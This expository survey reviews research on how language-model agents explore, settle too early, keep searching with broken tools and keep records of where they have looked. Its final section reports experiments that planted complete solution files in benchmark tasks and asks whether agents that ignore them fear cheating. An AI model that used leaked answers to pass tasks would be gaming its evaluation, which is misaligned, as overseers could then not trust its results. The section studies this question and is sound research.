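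The quicker route uses a machine that makes the key to any door the agent points it at. To build the machine, the agent has to combine two particular types of shard. Other combinations do nothing. The instructions list "combine" as a possible action but never mention the machine, so the agent has to try combining things without knowing whether it will gain anything.

The limit on actions comes from a standard result in probability, the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get at least one of everything. Suppose there are n doors and the agent already has k different keys. The next key is new with probability (n − k)/n, so the agent needs n/(n − k) examinations on average to get a new one. Adding these up from the first key to the last gives

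n/n + n/(n − 1) + … + n/1 = n × Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For five doors, H₅ is about 2.28, so the agent needs 11.4 examinations on average to collect all the keys and 5 more actions to open the doors, for a total of 16.4. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues set the budget by multiplying this total by 1.2 and rounding down, which would give 19 actions. They tested 9, 10 and 11 doors rather than five. For ten doors, the average is 29.3 + 10 = 39.3 actions and the budget is 47.

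An agent that ignores the machine can use 37 of its 47 actions to examine doors, which gives it an 80.9% chance of finding all ten keys. Using the machine is faster and safer. With four types of shard, an agent needs an average of 8.3 examinations to collect one of each and 3.5 attempts to find the right pair. Making and using ten keys then takes at most 20 actions, for about 32 in total. With two types of shard, the agent has only one pair to try, and the total is 24. Combining them takes one action and would save about 15.

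The researchers split an agent's success into parts:

- Curiosity (C) is the probability that the agent at some point holds the two shards it needs.
- Recognition (R) is the probability that it builds the machine, given that it holds them.
- Efficiency (E) is the probability that it opens every door, given that it has built the machine.

The overall success rate is C × R × E + G, where G is the probability of opening every door without the machine. An agent with C = 0.9, R = 0.2 and E = 0.9 builds the machine and wins in about 16% of episodes. If it wins another 60% of episodes without the machine, its overall success rate is 76%, and a reader couldn't tell from that number alone how rarely it tried the machine.

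The agent needs little curiosity in this game because it gets shards along with the keys. With four types of shard, an agent that picks everything up has an 89% chance of holding the right two after ten examinations. For recognition, however, it has to risk trying something that has never earned a reward.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues ran 180 episodes with each of ten models. They charted the three rates without exact figures, so only the trends are available. Among Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and among the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, overall success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, though efficiency dipped for the middle Qwen model. Recognition fell with size, as Opus built the machine less often than Haiku, and the largest Qwen model built it less often than the 4-billion-parameter one.

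The charts leave out four models that built the machine too rarely for a reliable estimate of efficiency. One was the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, so recognition doesn't simply fall as models grow. The pattern among the remaining six rests on two short series. In a variant of the game, the agent has to combine shards into a bigger shard and then combine two of those into the machine. Sonnet and Opus were much less likely than Haiku to make the first combination, but models that had made it went on to the second at similar rates whatever their size. This suggests that the larger models hold back at the first step, although the runs that got past it may simply have been those in which the model explored more.

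In a second experiment, researchers asked Qwen models to do long division and offered them between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool was supposed to solve the problem, but every tool the model tried returned "no result". The researchers then treated each tool in turn as the working one and calculated how often the model would have found it. For Qwen3.5, the rate fell from 29% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 10%, 5% and 2% for the larger ones. Overall success rose from 46% to 88%, because the larger models could do the division themselves. They therefore lost little by ignoring unknown tools, which probably explains why they tried fewer of them. That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3 32B, which solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still found the working tool only 6% of the time.

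The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which. The tools still gave no feedback on progress, but Qwen3.5 27B went from 0.2 tool calls per problem to 5.6, and its chance of finding the right tool rose from 2% to 60%. Qwen3 32B's chance rose from 6% to 85%.

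## Settling too early on a poor answer

An agent that does explore can still stop too soon. In a simple test of this, a player has a fixed number of presses to earn as much as possible from five buttons, each of which pays either 1 or nothing at random. One button pays 60% of the time and the other four pay 40% of the time. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-4 this test in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, with 500 presses per run and a plain list of its past results. In more than 60% of the 20 runs, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then never went back to it.

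A little bad luck at the start can make an agent settle on a poor answer. The best button gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time, and an agent that always chooses the button with the highest average so far may never try it again. In 48% of its 100-press runs, a program that followed this rule never pressed the best button in the second half. GPT-4 with the basic prompt did the same in 5 of 10 runs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of each button's presses and average reward, and an instruction to reason before answering. When the table was removed, GPT-4 again failed to explore well.

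### Three searches with a hidden best answer

Each exploratory press in the button game may reduce the agent's reward, which gives it a reason to stop exploring. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) removes that reason by counting only the best score of the whole run. In each of its three tasks, the model submits one query per turn and gets back an exact score. The prompt includes the query budget and every earlier query and score. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple search program for each task.

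In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by naming numbers between 0 and 10. The curve is the sum of eight hills of the form h × exp(−(x − c)²/w), where h is the height, c is the centre and w sets the width. Seven are decoys with heights from 1 to 5. The eighth, the "needle", has a height of 20 but is only 0.17 wide halfway up. At 0.3 from its centre, it adds only about 0.002 (20 × e⁻⁹) to the score. The score therefore changes almost everywhere, but nearly all of the changes come from decoys. The program divides the range into equal strips and uses 80% of its queries to test one random point in each. It uses the rest near the best point it has found.

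In TreeSearch, each of 772 nodes has a hidden value. The model starts at the root and can query any node next to one it already knows. Six branches leave the root, and each divides into five chains. Three branches are traps, which start at 2, rise by 1 a step for six steps, and then rise by 1 every fourth step until they end at 16. The three good branches start at 1 and rise by 4 a step, reaching 45 at the twelfth node. The program picks at random among the available nodes but favours those whose parent has a high value. For example, a node whose parent has a value of 9 is about 4.5 times as likely to be queried next as one whose parent has a value of 3.

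In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden clauses it has satisfied. A clause is satisfied when certain variables all have the right values. Eighty are copies of one "gold" clause about four variables. The other 40 involve only the remaining 11 variables, so they give no information about those four. The program tries random settings for half its budget, then changes one random variable at a time in the best setting so far.

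### Scores with 48 queries

The table shows average scores as a share of the maximum for seven of the ten model settings. The GPT-5 models ran at minimal reasoning effort unless marked otherwise.

| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
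| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

A HillSearch run that misses the needle can score at most about 0.24, and one that finds it usually scores close to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.72 and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.33, so they probably found the needle in somewhat over 60% and about 12% of runs, respectively. No model beat the program on any task. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, came close to it on TreeSearch and scored 28 points more than GPT-5, so larger models don't always do better on these tasks.

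JafariRaviz and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-7B used its queries. In one failed HillSearch run, the model spread its first six queries along the line and put the other 42 close to hills it had already found. In TreeSearch, it usually followed whichever chain it had entered to the end. In MaxSatSearch, it often changed only one variable at a time, and in some runs it kept submitting the same setting after getting a high score. The researchers charted only this model's runs, so GPT-5 may have lost points in other ways.

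Larger budgets helped less than they should have. When the budget rose from 36 queries to 48, GPT-5 improved from 0.58 to 0.63 on TreeSearch and from 0.68 to 0.78 on MaxSatSearch, but fell from 0.85 to 0.72 on HillSearch. The fall may be due to chance, since each average is uncertain by about 0.05. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 on TreeSearch with 36 queries and 0.72 with 60. Over a wider range of budgets, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini both gained much less from extra queries than the programs did.

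### Why small changes miss the gold clause

The gold clause is a small version of the silent key hunt. Its four variables have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and only one scores. Getting three variables right scores the same as getting none right.

A random setting satisfies the gold clause one time in 16, so at least one of 48 independent random settings satisfies it about 95% of the time (1 − (15/16)⁴⁸). The program makes only 24 random tries, at least one of which succeeds 79% of the time. This accounts for most of its average score of 0.84.

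Suppose an agent starts from one random guess, changes one variable at a time, and keeps a change only if the score rises. If two of the four gold variables are wrong, correcting one leaves the score unchanged, so the agent reverses the correction. It can succeed only if its first guess has at most one of the four wrong. Of the 16 possible combinations, one has none wrong and four have exactly one wrong, so the chance is 5/16, or 31%. The other 44 or so queries can improve the score only on the ordinary clauses, which are worth a third of the total.

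The agent does better if it also keeps changes that leave the score the same, because the four gold variables can then change without raising the score. With random single changes, its chance of satisfying the gold clause within 48 queries rises to about 53%. This is still much worse than random guessing, since only 4 in 15 changes affect a gold variable and many of those undo earlier ones. A fresh random setting can correct several variables at once. The agent temporarily gives up progress on the ordinary clauses, but it can recover that progress later because the prompt still contains its best setting.

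### A tree that gives feedback at every step

TreeSearch always gives the agent some signal, yet GPT-5 scored lower on it than on MaxSatSearch (0.63 against 0.78), and also lower relative to the program's score. A misleading signal can therefore do as much harm as a missing one, although the two tasks differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

The misleading cue in this tree is also easy to detect. A trap leads only at the first node, by 2 to 1, and the good branch is ahead by 5 to 3 at the second. An agent could query the first two nodes of all six branches with 12 queries, then follow a good chain to its end with 10 more, using 22 of its 48 queries. The prompt states that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so an agent that sees a rise of 4 knows that no chain climbs faster. The models had enough feedback to find the best value but didn't compare enough branches.

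The harness may have encouraged this. After each query, it listed only the newly available nodes. For an agent partway down a chain, that meant only the next node down. The harness indicated that earlier nodes were still open but didn't list them again.

### Splitting the budget into separate runs

JafariRaviz and colleagues split the same 48-query budget among several runs that shared no information, then kept the best result.

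| Model and task | One run of 48 | Two of 24 | Three of 16 | Four of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HillSearch | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5, TreeSearch | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, MaxSatSearch | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HillSearch | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TreeSearch | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxSatSearch | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

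Splitting a query budget into several short runs can't help a searcher that already uses the budget as well as possible in one long run. A long run could ask all the queries from four short runs, one after another, and get the same scores, so its best result would be at least as good. This works in TreeSearch too, because every short run starts at the root and the combined queries still form a connected set. So if splitting improves a model's results, the model was wasting queries in its long runs.

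Restarting helps when a short run is nearly as likely to succeed as a long one. Suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 23% of the time. At least one of four independent short runs then succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.77⁴). A model that makes its main choice in the first few queries fits this pattern, since restarting lets it choose again and loses little progress.

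The same reasoning applies to the gold clause. In a run of 12 guesses, an agent that keeps only improvements can test 11 single changes after its first guess. If it makes four such runs, each starting from a random guess, at least one satisfies the clause about 68% of the time, compared with 31% for one long run. GPT-5 gained little from splitting its guesses into separate runs on this task, and the differences could be due to chance.

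GPT-5's large gain on TreeSearch depended on the length of the runs. Twelve queries are exactly enough to reach the end of a good chain. Half the branches are good, so four random choices include at least one good branch 94% of the time. With 36 queries in total, splitting them into three runs of 12 raised GPT-5's score from 0.58 to 0.93. With four runs of nine, it scored only 0.65, because nine queries can reach a value of at most 33 out of 45, or 0.73. To choose a good split, a designer has to know roughly how long a successful search takes.

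### Replacing the record with a summary

The researchers also tried replacing the transcript with a summary at regular intervals, but only with Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries, the model's best HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62, using six summaries. Its best TreeSearch score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and its best MaxSatSearch score from 0.45 to 0.66, both using four summaries.

The summary contained no new facts about the task, but it could have helped in several ways. For HillSearch, a program sorted the past queries by position and listed the unexplored gaps, so the model didn't have to keep track of them itself. In the note, the model was also told that it was a new agent taking over from another one, and was asked whether the previous agent had got stuck. The experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

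Deleting the transcript may account for much of the gain. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling the history in eight environments, including mazes and a simulated shop. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history. It averaged 68.9 when the harness deleted all but the latest exchange every time the history reached 12 exchanges, and 68.8 when the harness also added a summary at each deletion. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.6 with its full history, 71.1 with deletion alone and 67.5 with deletion and summaries.

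Wan and colleagues think long histories hurt because models imitate their own earlier replies. When writing a reply, models drew heavily on the words at the same position in their previous replies, and more so as the history grew. The evidence is partly correlational and comes from small models, but the gain from deletion alone is hard to explain if the models mainly needed a better-organised record.

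### Newer models and longer reasoning

*Failing to Explore* used small models or low reasoning effort throughout. GPT-5 ran only at minimal effort, and none of the models could write and run a search program. The main tables cover one instance of each task. Results on six further instances were mostly similar, but on one, a MaxSatSearch instance with 36 queries, GPT-5 beat the program 0.83 to 0.74. The largest check covered 50 random instances per task, but only with Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42 on the three tasks, compared with 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77 for the programs.

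Newer models have similar problems in a simulated laboratory. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 four-letter strings. Each reading had an error of about 7%, so retesting a string could be worthwhile. On an artificial set of values, two scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for retesting strings. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. The two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, used over 90%.

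All five models finished with a slightly worse string than the simplest scripted strategy did. Their picks scored 7.62 to 7.76, against 7.87 for the script and 8.76 for the best string. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the script, 6.36 to 6.09, but that could be luck. The models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so these results may understate what they can do.

Opus 4.7 and the two older models still spent half or more of their measurements on old strings when every reading was exact and a repeat could teach them nothing, so noise doesn't explain all the re-testing. A tidy table of past readings changed their re-testing by at most five percentage points, but a list of untried strings reduced it in all three. The environment rejected all but 7% of possible strings, so these models probably went back to old strings because they had trouble thinking of new valid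 ones. The HillSearch summaries may have helped for a similar reason, since they listed gaps where the model had not yet looked.

Reasoning before each choice doesn't reliably solve the problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, with reasoning on, on choosing chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they mostly chose experiments close to ones already in the prompt. Stating a stronger intention to explore didn't lead to more novel choices, and telling the models to explore made no difference.

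Akke and colleagues then gave the models a statistical tool and removed the past results from the prompt, though the tool could still use them. The models' choices became much more exploratory, but their scores showed no clear overall change. Staying close to good results isn't always a mistake, because some datasets reward searching near them.

An earlier experiment had suggested that longer reasoning would solve this problem. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 turns, GPT-4o discovered 35 elements, people discovered 42 on average, and o1, a model trained to reason at length, discovered 177. Most of the models tended to choose elements they had used little, but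 unlike people and o1, they gave almost no weight to how many further combinations an element might make possible.

In the first two layers of Llama 3.1 70B, Pan and colleagues found signals related to the model's choices and to how rarely it had used an element. The signal for an element's future usefulness was strongest at layer 72. They concluded that the model decides before working out which elements are useful. That goes further than the evidence, because weakening the late signal reduced its influence on the model's choices, so late layers must still affect them. o1's lead may also reflect better knowledge of the game's recipes. In *Failing to Explore*, medium reasoning effort lowered GPT-5 mini's scores on two tasks and left the third almost unchanged.

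### Searching on after the results become useless

Some agents make what looks like the opposite mistake and keep searching when they should answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool, a budget of eight actions, and questions that required two facts. In some runs the tool was broken and returned only paragraphs about other questions. The researchers asked the agents whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question wouldn't affect the search. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time.

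They rarely acted on that judgement. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284. Haiku could often have answered correctly at that point, since it got 114 of the 284 right when the harness forced it to answer.

The basic prompt didn't mention the budget or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have been reasonable. When the prompt stated both, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on their last action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and were no more accurate. They also didn't stop searching in response to a running count of useless results.

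Forcing the agent to stop worked better. After five useless results in a row, the harness removed every action except answering. Haiku's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, averaged over six patterns of working and broken search. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, to some extent, stopped in response to the evidence without the rule, and it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. The rule suits tools that recover quickly or not at all, because it can cut off a search just before a tool starts working again.

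### Whether the two mistakes share a cause

Agents may keep querying the same hill, or keep searching with a broken tool, because they tend to continue whatever they have just been doing. Imitation of earlier replies would explain this, since each nearby query or repeated search would make another more likely. Deleting the history helps small models explore, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it helps agents stop.

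Wan and colleagues report some evidence on when agents stop, from difficult web-research questions. When the agent could see its last six exchanges, it answered before the step limit in 27% of attempts, and those early answers scored 56%. When the harness regularly replaced the whole history with a summary, the agent answered early in 64% of attempts, but those answers scored only 37%. Deleting the history without a summary left early answers at 29%. A shorter history can therefore make an agent stop sooner without making it better at choosing when to stop.

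Repetition also can't explain how much reasoning changed Qwen3-32B's behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' test. When the tool was broken, the model answered from memory on 11% of questions with reasoning off and 97% with reasoning on. When the tool would have recovered after two bad results, the model with reasoning on answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. Turning reasoning on moved the model from stopping too late to stopping too early, and a longer run of useless results didn't make it clearly more likely to stop in either setting.

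*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's failure to act on what it knows the "knowing-doing gap". The term fits the agents that judged results useless and kept searching, but it fits early settling less well. Akke and colleagues found that their models tried to act on their intention to explore but couldn't tell which experiments would be informative. Likewise, the models that re-tested old strings improved when they had a list of new ones. Imitation may contribute both to searching too long and to settling too early, but the remedies that worked differ. Forcing Haiku to answer was enough because it often knew the answer already. A model stuck on a decoy hill hasn't found the needle yet, so it has to keep searching.

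## Remembering where one has looked and recognising a find

Suppose two agents stand in the same cell of a room and see the same bare floor. One has searched the left half of the room and the other the right half, so they should walk in opposite directions, but they can't tell this from what they see. In a search where nothing signals progress, an agent has only its record of where it has looked to decide where to go next.

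An agent needs to remember the places it has visited and the openings it has passed without going through. If the task has several steps, the agent must also remember things that were no use when it saw them, such as a locked door it passed before finding the key.

### Subtasks hidden on a map

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, tested these kinds of memory in 13 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent moves around a grid, seeing only its own cell and which of the four directions are open. A few cells hold subtasks with random four-character names, such as D7UX, so the model can't guess their order from the names. The agent completes some subtasks just by reaching them. Others have prerequisites, so an agent that reaches them too early has to come back. Small maps have four subtasks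 and large maps have eight, including one that is the goal.

In an empty cell, the harness reports that the agent found nothing and lists the open directions. When the agent finds a subtask, it learns which subtasks come before and after it, but not where they are. The agent gets no score or distance reading between finds.

The budget is three moves per open cell. A depth-first search that steps back whenever it has no unvisited neighbour visits every cell in fewer than two moves per cell. That leaves about a third of the budget for returning to subtasks.

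### Which moves count as errors

Grams and colleagues compared scores to separate failing to find things from failing to go back for them. Park and colleagues instead classify individual moves. At each step, a program works out the target set, the cells worth heading for, from which subtasks are ready. A subtask is ready when the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites.

- If no subtask is ready, the targets are all the cells the agent knows it can reach but hasn't visited. It has to explore.
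- If the goal is ready, the goal's cell is the only target. The agent has to exploit what it knows.
- If only other subtasks are ready, the targets are their cells plus any known unvisited cells. The agent may do either, unless it has no unvisited cells left.

For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 7 started in cell 5 and has just walked through cell 4 into cell 3. It knows that cells 2 and 6 are open but has visited neither. It saw the goal in cell 4 but hasn't found the goal's one prerequisite. No subtask is ready, so the targets are cells 2 and 6.

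Entering a new cell or completing a ready subtask is a progress event, which is never an error. If the agent now stepped into cell 2, the program would reset its count of repeated moves. Suppose the agent instead walks back to cell 5, returns to 3, walks to 5 again, and only then enters 6. Each of its first six moves brings it closer to either cell 2 or cell 6, so a rule based on distance alone would never detect an agent pacing between two targets.

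The stale score catches it. Since the last progress event, the program adds up three things:

- c, the number of closed loops in the agent's path, which equals links used − cells visited + 1
- e, the number of times the agent has crossed any link beyond the second crossing
- n, the number of times it has been in any cell beyond the second visit

The score is S = c + e + n, and a move that raises S is an exploration error. The allowance of two matches depth-first search, which never crosses a link more than twice. In the corridor, S stays at 0 for the first four moves. The fifth move, from 3 to 4, is the third crossing of that link and the third visit to cell 4, so S rises to 2. The sixth move crosses the link between 4 and 5 for the third time and raises S to 3, so both moves are errors. The seventh move, into cell 6, is a progress event.

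The agent wasted four moves by turning back at cell 5, and the rule flagged two of them. Park and colleagues made the rule lenient so that it would flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would make.

Now suppose cell 6 holds the missing prerequisite. The goal is ready, so cell 4 becomes the only target. If the agent steps to 5 and then back to 6, the second step immediately counts as an exploitation error because it leads away from cell 4. But the formula misses the case where the agent continues into cell 7 when it could turn back and finish, because entering a new cell always counts as progress.

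The exploration error rate is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps where exploring was a valid choice. The exploitation error rate works the same way. When both choices were valid, an error counts towards both rates.

### Exploration errors and success

Across the models, exploration error on a log scale accounted for nearly all of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947), and exploitation error for almost none (R² = 0.006). The best models reached the goal in every attempt.

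The task itself partly explains the first result. An agent can't finish until it has found the subtasks it needs, and an agent that fails keeps moving until its budget runs out, so it has more time to retrace its steps. The task also helps explain the second result, because an agent that finds very little rarely has a subtask ready and so has few chances to make exploitation errors. Park and colleagues warn that the rates depend on the path each agent took and shouldn't be used on their own to rank agents.

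Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but they moved differently in the second half of an attempt. Opus tended to go directly to known places, while Gemini kept visiting new cells on the way.

Adding a sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt that told it to prioritise unvisited cells gave the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate of the four prompts tested. Adding a sentence that told it to prioritise subtasks that were ready gave the lowest exploitation error.

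### Giving the agent a written map

By default, the model had to work from the transcript of its moves and observations. In another experiment, an ordinary program kept a record and added it to the prompt at every step. The record listed the visited cells, the known cells not yet visited, the walls, the subtasks found so far with their prerequisites, and the subtasks now ready. All of this followed from observations the model already had.

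| Model and prompt | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, transcript only | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with record | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1, transcript only | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with record | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

Each row covers 27 attempts, so Gemini went from 14 successes to 24 and GPT-4.1 from 17 to 25. The models could follow a good search plan but had trouble working one out from a long transcript. Like the summaries that helped Qwen2.5-7B in the query tasks, the record combined several kinds of help. It organised the history, identified the unexplored edges, and showed which subtasks were ready. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

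Park and colleagues also tried restoring meaningful names. On four hand-made maps, they labelled the subtasks, which were steps in a pasta recipe, either with codes or with names such as "Tomato Pasta". GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts with codes and 9 of 20 with names, and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 5 of 20 either way, but its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 with names. Park and colleagues conclude that meaningful names can guide one model's search and distract another's. With so few attempts, even GPT-4.1's gain could be due to chance.

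### When a record isn't enough

A program kept the record in that experiment, whereas some versions of the task in *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) required models to keep their own. The paper tested ten models on images of handwritten digits hidden behind a mask. Each model moved a small window over an image, one step at a time, until it named the digit. In one version, the prompt kept every earlier glimpse. In others, the harness deleted the old glimpses and left the model with its own notes, written as free text or as a map with coordinates.

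No kind of record was best for every model. This is consistent with the gains from a written map, because the notes replaced the earlier observations instead of adding to them, and a model can make mistakes in its own map. The models also often named a digit with much of their budget unused. When an image held two digits, they often stopped before seeing the whole image.

A model can search poorly even when it has a complete record of where it has looked. In the text grids that Sandfuchs and colleagues built, the harness marks every uncovered cell, so the model never has to remember what it has seen. On the hardest of the three maps, random moves uncovered 35.6% of the cells. Without worked examples, only four of the nine models did better: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini (62.9%), GPT-OSS-120B (58.6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (43.0%). The other five uncovered between 16% and 29%.

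Apart from the map, the prompt recorded only the last move. An agent walking back and forth over ground it had already uncovered therefore saw the same map each time, with no sign that it had been doing this for dozens of moves. Sandfuchs and colleagues left out the longer history because they had found it led to confusion and looping. The maps also required more work from the model than the written record, which gave the coordinates of the unvisited cells. A model reading a map made of characters has to find a question mark and plan a route to it. This may be why the written record helped more, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

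### Three key fragments and a door

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game in which the agent has to collect three key fragments and then open an exit door. The agent sees a window of 5 by 5 cells and can use energy to learn more. The action "scan" widens the view for one step, and "measure" reveals the contents of nearby hidden cells. "Interact" opens the door or triggers a special tile, whose effect the agent has to discover. The prompt includes recent actions and events but no map.

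The game is hard for reasons besides the search. Some observations are wrong, moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, and the agent jumps to another cell every 50 steps. The table gives success rates over 50 games per grid size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
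| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Differences of ten points between models could be luck. The best possible score is probably below 100%. The default layout contains only two fragments, so the agent has to get the third from a special tile or a hidden cell. Each of the two special tiles yields a fragment only if the agent has plenty of energy, and then only half the time. Even with enough energy, the agent gets no fragment from either tile in 25% of games, so a perfect player would fail those games if the hidden cells held no fragment.

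Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tracked what the agents did in the ten steps after reaching each fragment count. The four stronger models scanned and measured most when they had no fragments. As they collected fragments, they sensed less and moved more, and several used "interact" much more often once they had all three, when the door will open. GPT-5 mini sensed the most at the start and still did some sensing after its first finds. It also needed the fewest steps in the games it won. Qwen3 used "interact" heavily at every stage and spent most of its energy early.

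Finding fragments may not have caused this change, though it looks like a sensible move from exploring to exploiting. An agent with no fragments is at the start of the game, when it has the most energy and knows the least, so its sensing might fall over time even if it found nothing. The agent could also see its fragment count and score at every step, so it didn't have to judge for itself whether it had made progress.

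### Seeing the answer and not using it

In a silent task, nothing signals that the agent has found what it needs, so the agent has to recognise the find itself. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. For the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and the software repairs in SWE-Bench, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs through simulated apps, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

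They counted a solution as seen if it appeared in any command's output, and as used if the agent's later commands mentioned it at all. The table gives the ranges across GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A trained on terminal tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
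| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The agents weren't ignoring the solutions because they found the tasks easy. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 40–46% of the ordinary tasks in each set.

On Terminal-Bench, when GPT-OSS-120B saw the file, it used it in 18% of attempts at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any effort level. With a basic prompt, the model used the file in 23% of Terminal-Bench attempts, and an instruction to explore and look into every file it found raised this to 37%. The same instruction raised success on the ordinary tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%.

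Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that make agents more curious also make them better at ordinary tasks, but one of their own results doesn't fit this. Giving GPT-OSS-120B an editing tool in one of their two harnesses raised its success on ordinary SWE-Bench tasks from 5.8% to 50.8% but lowered its use of planted solutions from 16.0% to 8.4%. An agent with a good routine can do well on ordinary tasks while paying less attention to anything unexpected.

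### Whether agents avoid the answer on purpose

An agent might leave a planted solution alone because it suspects a trap or thinks that using it would be cheating. In that case, ignoring it would be good behaviour rather than a failure to recognise a find.

Engländer and colleagues tested part of this explanation by having GLM-4.7 classify how agents reacted when they saw the solution and didn't use it. For each such attempt by GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-4.7 itself, it read the agent's reasoning from the next three turns. It found no agent that suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the solution file in 50.0% of them and mentioned it without planning to open it in another 44.6%. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7 didn't mention the solution command in 99.6%. In one AppWorld attempt, GPT-OSS-120B listed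 "solution" among the available apps, then looked up phone contacts.

The classification had no separate category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. It also relied on what the agents wrote, and a model trained not to cheat might leave an answer file alone without saying why.

Renaming the file gives better evidence about whether agents ignore leaked answers for fear of cheating. Opening a README.md is normal practice, and an agent has no reason to expect a leaked answer inside. Yet when the solution was in a README.md on Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used it in 37.5% of attempts, almost the same as the 37.1% for solution.sh. It saw the README in 82% of attempts, so it left the file unopened in more than half of those. Fear of cheating can't easily explain that, though it remains a possible explanation on AppWorld, where the help page openly described what the command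 did and agents used it least.

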